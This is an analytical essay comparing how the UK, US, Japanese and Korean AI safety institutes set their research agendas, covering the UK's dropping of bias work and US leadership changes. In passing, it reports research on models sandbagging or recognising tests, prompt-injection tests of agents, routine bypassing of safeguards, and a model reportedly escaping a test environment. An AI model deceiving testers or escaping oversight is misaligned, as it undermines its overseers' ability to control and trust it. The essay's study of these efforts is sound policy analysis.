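Kyle gave the fullest account of the change in his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the institute's staff were scientists who were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were not looking into freedom of speech. They were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. He announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models from any country.

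The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quoted Kyle promising that its work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias before. Kyle took roughly that position in Parliament ten days later. In his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described the new name as a better match for the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

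Rishi Sunak had promised a broader remit when he announced the institute in October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, he said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. A week later the government repeated the promise in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and gave the analysis of training data for bias as an example of the tools the institute would provide. After the summit, a committee chair asked Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk. He replied "I think it is a safety risk", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

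### The founding paper and the 2025 agenda

Two documents show what changed in more detail. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is the founding paper, which ministers presented to Parliament in November 2023. It set out four areas for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities (skills that could serve both useful and harmful purposes), societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, came out less than three months after the renaming. It has six risk domains:

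1. Cyber misuse
2. Dual-use science
3. Criminal misuse
4. Autonomous systems
5. Societal resilience
6. Human influence

The agenda also covers methods for measuring what models can do, and three kinds of research on solutions: safeguards against misuse, control and alignment.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Part of dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse | Kept, with its own heading |
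| Biology and chemistry | Part of dual-use capabilities | Dual-use science | Kept, with its own heading |
| Other crime | No separate item | Criminal misuse | Added |
| Manipulation and psychological effects | Part of societal impacts | Human influence | Kept and renamed |
| Jobs, markets and infrastructure | Not an evaluation priority | Societal resilience | Added |
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Part of societal impacts | None | Dropped |
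| Privacy harms | Part of societal impacts | None | Dropped |
| Safeguards | System safety and security | Safeguard analysis | Kept |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Autonomous systems, control, alignment | Kept and expanded |

Ministers had therefore kept part of the social agenda. In its research on human influence, the institute planned to study whether chatbots can manipulate people, whether users form one-sided emotional bonds with them, and whether their advice on health or careers improves people's wellbeing. In one experiment, a "detective" chats with another player, who may be lying, and tries to work out that player's gender. A person or a chatbot can play either role, so researchers can measure how well a model deceives and reads people. In its research on societal resilience, the institute planned to use interviews, field observation and quantitative data to track risks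 such as over-reliance on AI and disruption to the labour market.

Discrimination is the topic the institute most clearly dropped. In 2023 the government listed biased outputs twice and systemic discrimination twice among the things the institute would evaluate, but neither appears in the 2025 agenda. The closest item is a plan to find out whether AI can deceive some groups of people more easily than others.

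The criminal misuse domain is the clearest addition. Its researchers had written a set of requests for help with crimes, including one for advice on embezzling from an employer without getting caught. They expanded the set by rewording the requests, gave them to a range of models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The method measures whether a model complies with a request and, according to the agenda, was limited to single written exchanges.

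The founding paper covered loss of control in one paragraph, but the institute went on to run three research programmes on it. One of their subjects was sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do or would do from its testers. The institute planned to test for models that misbehave too rarely for a small sample of tests to catch, that wait to misbehave until a date when testing should be over, or that recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The control researchers concentrated on AI systems working inside AI companies, where a model could reach sensitive code. The alignment researchers wanted to keep systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

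Some of the difference arises because the founding paper was a plan written before most of the work began, while the agenda describes teams that already existed. The institute also left its dual-use science work and other sensitive research out of the published agenda, but the omitted research is unlikely to include work on discrimination, which has little reason to be secret.

### The critics and the government's reply

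Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected most directly to the government institute dropping its focus on bias. He told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the government risked leaving unaddressed a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. His employer had some standing to comment, because the founding paper had listed it among the organisations whose work the government institute's social evaluations would build on.

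Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier AI in defence. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry, and did not mention bias.

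Birtwistle also asked whether the government still had a plan to address bias. Kyle (2025) replied in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they adopt. This is a reasonable division of labour for AI in hiring or banking, but Kyle did not say who would test frontier models for discrimination before release. The institute was unusually well placed to do this because companies gave it early access to their models.

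He did not answer Khlaaf's objection in the letter. In Munich he had described the institute's work as based on its partnerships with AI companies, and the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on public services the same day. The institute could not easily have followed her advice, because it had no legal power to demand a model from a company.

### Washington and the growth plan

Many observers thought ministers had cut the social agenda to please the Trump administration, and the timing supports them. Axios (2025) reported the planned change on 13 February, alongside a speech Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris that week, in which he said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the US had both just refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought the institute's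 revised mission was part of a British strategy of aligning with Trump.

Kyle's choice of words supports this explanation too. He twice ruled out work on freedom of speech, although the founding paper had never given the institute that task. A British audience had little need for that reassurance, so it makes more sense as a message to American conservatives who associated AI safety with censorship. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, found a similar pattern on the institute's public pages, where "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience" and a reference to "unequal outcomes" had been removed. The US government renamed its institute in June 2025.

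None of this shows that American officials asked for the change, and Kyle gave another reason. In a television interview that Brooksl reported, he said he had spent six or seven months watching the institute work on chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". A wish to please Washington also does not explain why so much research on loss of control survived, since Vance had dismissed safety in general.

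The growth plan explains less of the change, because ministers had justified the original taskforce in almost the same words in April 2023, when bias was still within its scope. Kyle said the renaming would build trust in AI so that businesses would adopt it, but a government that cared only about growth could have gone much further. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) urged ministers to create an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI, and complained that they had instead strengthened their focus on "narrow AI risk".

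### Had the work always been about security?

Hogarth, the chair, said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". He was right about the emphasis, since the 2023 taskforce had security officials on its board and began with cyber and biological dangers. The founding paper also included a promise to draw on the defence and national security community.

However, his statement is wrong as a full description of the institute. The founding paper gave societal impacts the same formal status as loss of control. In February 2024 Hogarth himself named a leader for that work, and the institute later ran some tests of social effects. It also invited grant applications on AI's effects on society.

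The meaning of "security" had changed as well. In the founding paper, AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers who might damage them or steal information. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon then counted as safety work, because "AI safety" covered every kind of harm, deliberate or accidental. In 2025 Kyle used "security" to mean national security and protection from crime. The new name fitted most of the staff's work only because ministers were using the word more broadly than in 2023.

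The evidence better supports a weaker version of Hogarth's claim, that bias had already become a minor subject. The institute's call for Systemic Safety Grants gave discrimination no visible priority in autumn 2024, several months before Kyle's speech and before Trump returned to office. The renaming probably ended a commitment the institute had been neglecting, rather than a large programme.

### Loss of control under a security label

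Some people worried about AI safety thought the institute had also dropped its work on loss of control. Meyer wrote that it no longer appeared to be focusing on the danger of AI running amok. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) concluded that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The mistake was understandable, because the press release mentioned weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images but not loss of control.

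In Munich, though, Kyle had said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs. In his letter and written statement, he warned more mildly that risks might come "from the models themselves". AISI was soon recruiting for its control and alignment teams explicitly to counter loss of control.

Staff did describe this work as security. A day after publishing the agenda, the AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote on LessWrong that it wanted to reduce "risks to safety and security" from AI systems that are not under human control. But staff were not hiding the subject from ministers. The agenda still uses the word "safety" freely and discusses superintelligence, and Kyle had publicly defended work on loss of control almost three months earlier.

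Staff may have helped persuade Kyle, although his speech drafts and briefings are not public. Officials usually draft ministers' speeches, and this one included the institute's own results, such as its finding that people could get around the safeguards of every model it had tested. On loss of control, Kyle relied mainly on Bengio's International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat the founding paper had placed inside the institute.

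The same report also makes his choice of subjects look more deliberate. According to Rachovitsa, it classes both bias and loss of control as malfunctions of AI systems. Kyle used the report to justify work on loss of control but ruled out work on bias, so the scientific evidence he cited cannot explain why he treated them differently. The reason must have been politics, staff advice or both.

By 2026 the security label needed less justification. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026), ministers said they would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. The institute had moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

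### Why bias was easier to drop

The institute may have stopped studying bias because its mandate no longer covered it. Ministers had excluded bias by name, and researchers in a government department could not openly ignore that. The original mandate rested on a policy paper rather than an act of Parliament, so a minister could change it in a speech. The mandate has stayed narrow since. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as a security research body that would need "a conscious political decision" to take on a wider role in checking commercial AI.

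In the fifteen months before February 2025, the institute had written permission to study discrimination but did little work on it, so a missing mandate cannot explain why it did so little. Staff with a background in the subject would probably have built more tests in that time, and an established programme would have made it harder for a minister to say that the institute had never focused on discrimination.

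The social research that survived also suggests that no one defended the study of bias. Summerfield, who led the work on societal impacts, was a cognitive neuroscientist, and his training suited experiments on persuasion and deception, which continued under a new heading. Under societal resilience, the institute promised to focus on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they cannot control or consent to. A welfare algorithm that treats some claimants unfairly would fit that description, so a determined researcher could have argued for studying it. The agenda's list of large-scale risks includes nothing of the kind.

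This evidence is suggestive at best. Relabelling a subject the minister had just excluded would have been riskier for researchers than relabelling one he had called catastrophic. The critics who spoke to the press came from outside the institute, but civil servants rarely criticise ministers in public, so the staff's silence does not show that they agreed. Different staff might have made bias a higher priority in 2024, but they probably could not have kept working on it under that name after Kyle's speech.

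## The US institute under changing leaders

The UK institute kept most of its senior researchers as ministers changed. The US institute has operated under two presidents, three names and several directors since 2024, while its budget has stayed at about $10 million a year. The steady budget makes it easier to see the effects of changes in leadership.

### The team of 2024

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the institute's first two leaders in February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had advised Biden on economic policy and worked on his executive order on AI. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had led NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework. In April Raimondo added five more people, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and launched the testing group that became METR.

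Christiano was the only one of the seven who had made his career in the safety community. Rob Reich, a senior adviser, was a political philosopher at Stanford, and Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, had worked on technology and human rights. Either could have argued for research on social harms. Raimondo also gave Christiano a more specific job than the British had given Geoffrey Irving, who filled a whiteboard with his own ideas. Christiano was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities of national security concern.

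A month before Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source said managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone. Raimondo herself reportedly gave the instruction to hire him.

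VentureBeat's story relied on "at least two" anonymous sources. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so the revolt could have been a few unhappy colleagues. VentureBeat published the story before Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano had replied to its questions. Raimondo went ahead with the appointment, and there were no reports of a wave of resignations afterwards.

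Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only expert named in the article, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the tasks in Biden's order, such as the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But he also understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive. They were used to careful measurement, and nobody had yet worked out how to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models.

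If the report is right, some people at NIST expected Christiano to change the institute's agenda, but that doesn't show that he did. His influence would also be harder to separate from Raimondo's, because if she personally chose an alignment researcher, she presumably wanted some of what he offered.

### Guidance on misuse

The institute's most detailed statement of its priorities is the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, which it published in July 2024. The draft contains voluntary guidelines for companies that build "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety.

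A developer following the guidelines starts with a list of threat profiles. Each one names a dangerous capability, the kind of person who might exploit it and how. The developer estimates how much harm would result, predicts the new model's abilities by comparing it with existing models, and decides in advance how much risk is unacceptable. If the risk from a stolen model would exceed that limit, the developer should change its plans or halt development until its security is good enough. Before release, it measures what the model can do and has outside experts try to get past the safeguards. It should release the model only if the remaining risk is within the limit, preferably with a margin.

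This method draws a good deal on work by the safety community and AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies that tied their precautions to dangerous capabilities, and the institute cited all three. It also cited METR on how much users can improve a model's performance after its release, which is one reason for the safety margin. But its sources also included researchers who thought that people warning about openly released models had paid too little attention to what attackers could already do without those models.

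The guidelines include very little about Christiano's own subject. They cover only deliberate misuse, and a note excludes accidental harm. The institute referred developers to other guidance on bias, discrimination and hallucination, including NIST's Generative AI Profile, published the same month.

Biden's order listed models that could evade human control through deception among its examples of dangerous models. The introduction to the institute's first draft instead treated deception as a form of misuse, in which a model might "aid deception and obfuscation" by someone else. The second draft, from January 2025, quotes the order's definition in a note but drops deception from the introduction's list of misuse scenarios.

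The institute still left out misalignment after MIRI complained that it was missing, even though an alignment researcher was head of AI safety and the president's order offered an opening to include it. This is strong evidence that hiring from the safety community doesn't automatically lead an institute to focus on loss of control. The staff may have planned to cover misalignment later, but they had not done so when Biden left office.

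The mandate explains the choice better. Biden had told the Commerce Department to write guidelines for testing dual-use models, and two of the three dangers in his definition of those models were weapons and cyberattacks. In October 2024 he issued a national security memorandum with further instructions for the institute. The second draft cites that memorandum as part of its basis and adds appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The institute also limited the new draft to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do. NIST released the draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office, and asked for comments by 15 March.

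Members of the safety community may have influenced the institute's mandate. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's adviser on AI, came from a Georgetown University centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying him at first, and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper's main example of his influence was restrictions on chip exports to China, not the institute's mandate, and it acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Any influence he had on the mandate would have come from the White House rather than from the institute's staff.

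### The joint tests with Britain

The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That autumn, it and the UK institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly before the model's release on 22 October. The two institutes ran separate tests on the same four subjects (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

| Subject | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
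| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research | Results not published |
| Cyberattacks | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed |
| Software and AI development | Nine public machine learning tasks | 14 families of tasks, just over half adapted from METR |
| Safeguards | Public methods of getting past them | Public and private methods |

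The tests of AI development are the most likely sign of Christiano's influence, since many safety researchers worry about AI speeding up its own development. In the American test, the model had to improve a machine learning program, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. The testers gave the original program 0% and the best human solution 100%:

normalised score = (model's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

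They counted scores below 0% as 0% and scores above 100% as 100%. Claude averaged 57% over five attempts at each of the nine tasks. It scored higher than the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two institutes gave more modest reasons for these tests than fear of runaway AI. They wanted to track the pace of AI progress, and they pointed out that a model unable to carry out a cyberattack might still help someone build one that could, a concern that a security official might share. Biden's October memorandum also told the US institute to test whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. However, it cannot have been the formal reason for this test, because he signed it two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude, when the institutes had already run the test. The staff may have proposed the subject, or they may have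 known what was in the draft memorandum.

The US institute's choice of tests had surprisingly little connection to Christiano's earlier work. It used a public academic benchmark for AI development and based its scoring on a procedure from OpenAI. The British used tasks from METR, the group Christiano had started, and relied largely on METR's figures for how long each task takes a human expert. His influence is easier to see in the British half of the report than in his own institute's. The British had also been working with METR, then called ARC Evals, since 2023, when Christiano was on their advisory board.

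The lack of original American tests may have had more to do with money and time. A small staff with brief access to a model would naturally choose existing tests. Public benchmarks also suited NIST, whose scientists value measurements that other laboratories can repeat. However, the answers to these benchmarks may have been in a model's training data.

The results did not show a large increase in danger. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Claude solved 32.5% of the American cyber challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. With extra software tools, Claude sometimes beat human experts on biology questions. Both institutes could routinely get past the safeguards they tested.

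In December the two institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Neither report measured bias or tested whether a model would deceive its developers or resist being shut down.

The US institute also set up a taskforce on national security testing in November 2024. It brought together the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments to study dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons, cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure. These departments would probably have wanted most of this work whoever was head of AI safety. They also had classified knowledge that neither Christiano nor NIST's measurement scientists could easily replace. Much of the taskforce's work is secret, though, and could include research on loss of control.

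### What companies agree to share

The institutes' priorities could also come from AI companies, which decide whether to share their unreleased models. If the companies share models mostly for tests of risks they already track, their own safety policies would determine much of the institutes' agenda.

The subjects tested in 2024 fit this explanation fairly well. Anthropic's policy had thresholds for weapons and autonomous AI research, and the company also monitored cyber capabilities. OpenAI tracked cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. A government tester could therefore compare its results with the company's own and give it information it could use before release. Tests for discrimination in hiring would have been less useful to either company in deciding whether to release a model.

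Even so, the companies might have accepted a bias test. They already published some results on bias, and there is no public example of either institute proposing such a test and being turned down. The institutes also left persuasion out of both joint tests, although OpenAI tracked it. The companies' policies are also connected to the safety community, because METR had promoted this kind of policy in 2023 and many of the companies' safety staff came from the same network.

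Limited access probably affected how the institutes tested more than what they tested. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that they had limited time with Claude and that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions. Under those conditions, a ready-made test of biology or programming is much easier to run than a new study of how a model behaves over months of use.

The US institute's work on Chinese models suggests that its reliance on companies for access to their models was not the main reason for its narrow agenda. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lets anyone download its main models, so the institute could have studied other subjects with them without needing permission. Instead, it studied their performance, security weaknesses and censorship, which were close to what the Trump administration had asked for.

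Britain's access to new models depended on Washington as well as on the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain got its access back after 17 days, but argue that the institute can no longer take it for granted. The request affected when the British could test a model, not which risks they could study. Still, it is good evidence that an institute built around unreleased models can lose its main activity because of another country's decision.

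### From safety to standards

Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security" for far too long (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*). He wanted CAISI to evaluate and improve American AI while keeping it secure.

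Lutnick kept part of the institute's earlier work. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also gained some plainly political tasks: comparing American models with those of foreign rivals, looking for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in the rivals' systems, and resisting foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

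CAISI published a long evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The agency found that they lagged American models in performance and security and were more likely to repeat the Chinese government's false or misleading claims. In one test, staff hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using American models.

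This work was technically similar to that of 2024, since the staff were still testing agents and safeguards, but the choice of models and the use of the results had changed. A finding that a model obeys malicious instructions was now used as an argument for buying American models. CAISI also began to study misleading political content because it came from China, though the earlier institute had mostly left that subject alone. A recruit's background in alignment or measurement would have made little difference to that decision.

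CAISI continued to evaluate Chinese models in 2026. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. In July CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted the institutes' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. He added that the model had escaped from a testing environment in August.

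### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. His best-known research at OpenAI examined whether a weak AI system can supervise a stronger one. The government had already dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name, so his selection suggests that the shortage of qualified people outside the safety community mattered at least as much as any sympathy with that community's views.

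Burns left within days. The Commerce Department told Mitchell that it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still joining, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his Anthropic ties.

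The press account is more convincing than the department's, which gives no reason. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had called the company a supply chain risk. None of these accounts suggests that the White House objected to Burns's research or his views on loss of control. His background mattered because it linked him to a company that was fighting the administration, which is not the kind of influence that critics of the safety community describe.

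His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

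Neither Fall nor Raman came from the safety community, but their appointments provide very little evidence about the effect of staff backgrounds. Fall stayed too briefly to build a research programme, and White House officials were taking over many of the important decisions by then.

### Control moves to the White House

Several of Trump's senior officials began to take AI risk more seriously in 2026. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, could threaten the financial system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). That helped reopen communication with Anthropic only a few months after its row with the Pentagon.

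These were mainly worries about cyberattacks and American strength. In June Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to submit new models for voluntary review. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as slimmed down and part of a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. The order could still have made CAISI more important, because someone had to review the models.

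Instead, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. It also describes a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would learn. The instruction covered reports on every kind of risk, so it did not single out alignment research.

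Members of both parties objected. At the end of June, Budd asked White House officials Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let CAISI resume publishing, as his office reported in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August, Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Both politicians were defending work that Trump's officials had encouraged a year earlier.

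The White House also left CAISI out when it announced Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber weaknesses, according to PYMNTS. The omission was odd because CAISI is the government's main civilian tester of AI cyber capabilities. It also makes it less plausible that the institute's troubles came simply from a shift in priorities from safety to cybersecurity. Rivalry between officials probably contributed a lot.

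At the end of September Trump announced that his government would officially call AI "superintelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that he thought "artificial" described the technology badly and that he favoured "tremendous self-regulation" by companies. Safety researchers have used "superintelligence" for decades to describe systems that might escape human control, but Trump used it as praise. After the announcement, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the new name doesn't indicate what the institute researches.

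In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government.

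By November officials had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to the White House, according to two anonymous former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Critics feared that politicians would soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the institute more attention and money. Both could be right. The halt in publishing makes it harder to check whether politicians are changing or hiding findings.

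Trump has paid some attention to loss of control. After reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, he asked companies in September to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and commissioned his science advisers to report on the risks. But the administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply. CAISI would be an obvious body to check, and its staff already have the technical skills.

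### Staff, political control and money

The table compares the institute's priorities under its three sets of political arrangements.

| Subject | 2024, under Biden | June 2025 to May 2026 | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Main subject | Main subject | Still tested, but regular public reports have stopped |
| Foreign models | Not a priority | A named task | Still tested |
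| Loss of control | Limited tests of AI development | Not a named task | No regular public reports |
| Bias and social harms | Left to other NIST staff | Mainly censorship and propaganda in Chinese models | Findings on Chinese propaganda no longer published |

Political control explains most of the changes. Lutnick added the work on foreign rivals, White House officials stopped the reports, and the White House apparently removed a director because of his former employer. The persistence test also supports this explanation, since testing for weapons and cyberattacks continued after the president changed and the first director left, while the subjects that changed most were the ones the new leaders cared about.

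The budget cannot explain those changes, because it stayed almost the same. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million at the start, and ABC News puts its current allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. The small budget does help explain the institute's limits throughout the period. A team of about a dozen people could use a public benchmark, but it could hardly have copied the UK institute's alignment teams and grant schemes, even if Christiano had wanted to. Lack of industry demand does not explain why the institute stayed small, since OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

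Staff background had the smallest visible effect. It may explain why the institute tested AI development before the president's memorandum required it, and why the misuse guidance relies on risk limits set in advance. NIST's own measurement staff would probably have been slower to do either, but they would very likely still have covered weapons and cyberattacks, as other NIST staff did in the Generative AI Profile.

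There is even less evidence that Christiano pushed aside work on bias. The institute referred developers to NIST's other guidance on the subject, which colleagues at the agency were writing at the same time. This was a sensible division of labour in 2024. It would have left a gap only in tests of unreleased models, which no other part of NIST could access.

Christiano had less freedom than Irving, a much smaller budget and less than a year before the administration changed. The American case therefore cannot show what a safety researcher would have done with British resources, but it does show that appointing one to a senior post is not enough to create an alignment programme. It also shows that a White House can redirect an institute much faster than staff can build one.

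## Institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France

The British and American institutes each hired at least one prominent researcher from the safety community. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France built their institutes largely from existing agencies, universities and research bodies, so these five institutes are the best available evidence of what an institute studies when people from other backgrounds run it. If staff backgrounds shaped the British agenda, the five should have worked less on loss of control and more on bias than the British institute did.

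### Japan

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan's institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later inside the IPA, a government agency for information technology. Twelve ministries and five research organisations take part in it. The director, Akiko Murakami, spent two decades at IBM Japan before becoming chief data officer of the insurer Sompo, where she still holds a senior post, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026).

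The Japan AI Safety Institute's remit includes bias. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a state in which "safety and fairness are maintained", along with privacy, security and transparency. The institute has no alignment programme, and most of its publications are guides for companies on how to evaluate an AI system, attack it to find weaknesses, manage its data, respond to incidents and appoint a chief AI officer. More than 30 organisations have joined its working groups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and product certification.

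Murakami's career fits this agenda well, but Japan's Cabinet Office gave a simpler explanation in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), its draft plan for strengthening the institute. The office admitted that the institute had produced only guides for companies because it lacked staff and money. The institute had 31 people, including some shared with other organisations. NEC and other contractors built the automated testing tool it released. It had not checked AI models for back doors, which are hidden ways to trigger harmful behaviour.

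Japan has since increased its spending, which tests this explanation. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered an expansion to about 200 people, the size of the UK institute, although under the Cabinet Office's schedule the staff will reach only 100 by the 2028 financial year. The government also set aside ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate that is about £44 million, or two-thirds of what the UK institute spends in a year.

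The plans for this money are more informative than the earlier guides. They include tests of what models write in Japanese, safety guidelines for AI agents, research on robots that work alongside people, and preparations for testing frontier models. The Cabinet Office wants tests within three years of whether models help with chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. It also wants the institute to advise officials who investigate discrimination in hiring and education. It asked ministries to lend the institute 13 people, including five for industry guidelines, data quality and certification, and three for security.

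Japan's governing party had told ministers to use the UK institute as their benchmark, so they knew the British model. They copied its size and its testing of frontier models, but not its work on alignment. A shortage of money therefore explains why Japan did so little testing, but does not fully explain its lack of interest in alignment.

### South Korea and France

South Korea's science ministry opened its institute in November 2024. The institute recruits through ETRI, a public electronics research institute. The safety institute's first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, is a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University and an expert in AI ethics and reliability, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. He is closer than most of the institutes' leaders to the kind of person critics of the UK institute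 might have preferred.

Loss of control was still on the Korean institute's agenda from the start. The Korea Times (2024) reported when the institute opened that it would lead the country's research on risks such as abuse and loss of control. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* lists bias under technical limitations, with malfunctions and hallucinations, and has a separate heading for loss of control, which covers autonomous replication and superintelligence.

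This list probably came from the international discussion that Britain started at Bletchley. South Korea co-hosted the next summit with Britain in May 2024 and set up its institute as a follow-up. Recruits from the safety community cannot explain the list, because the institute had barely begun to hire.

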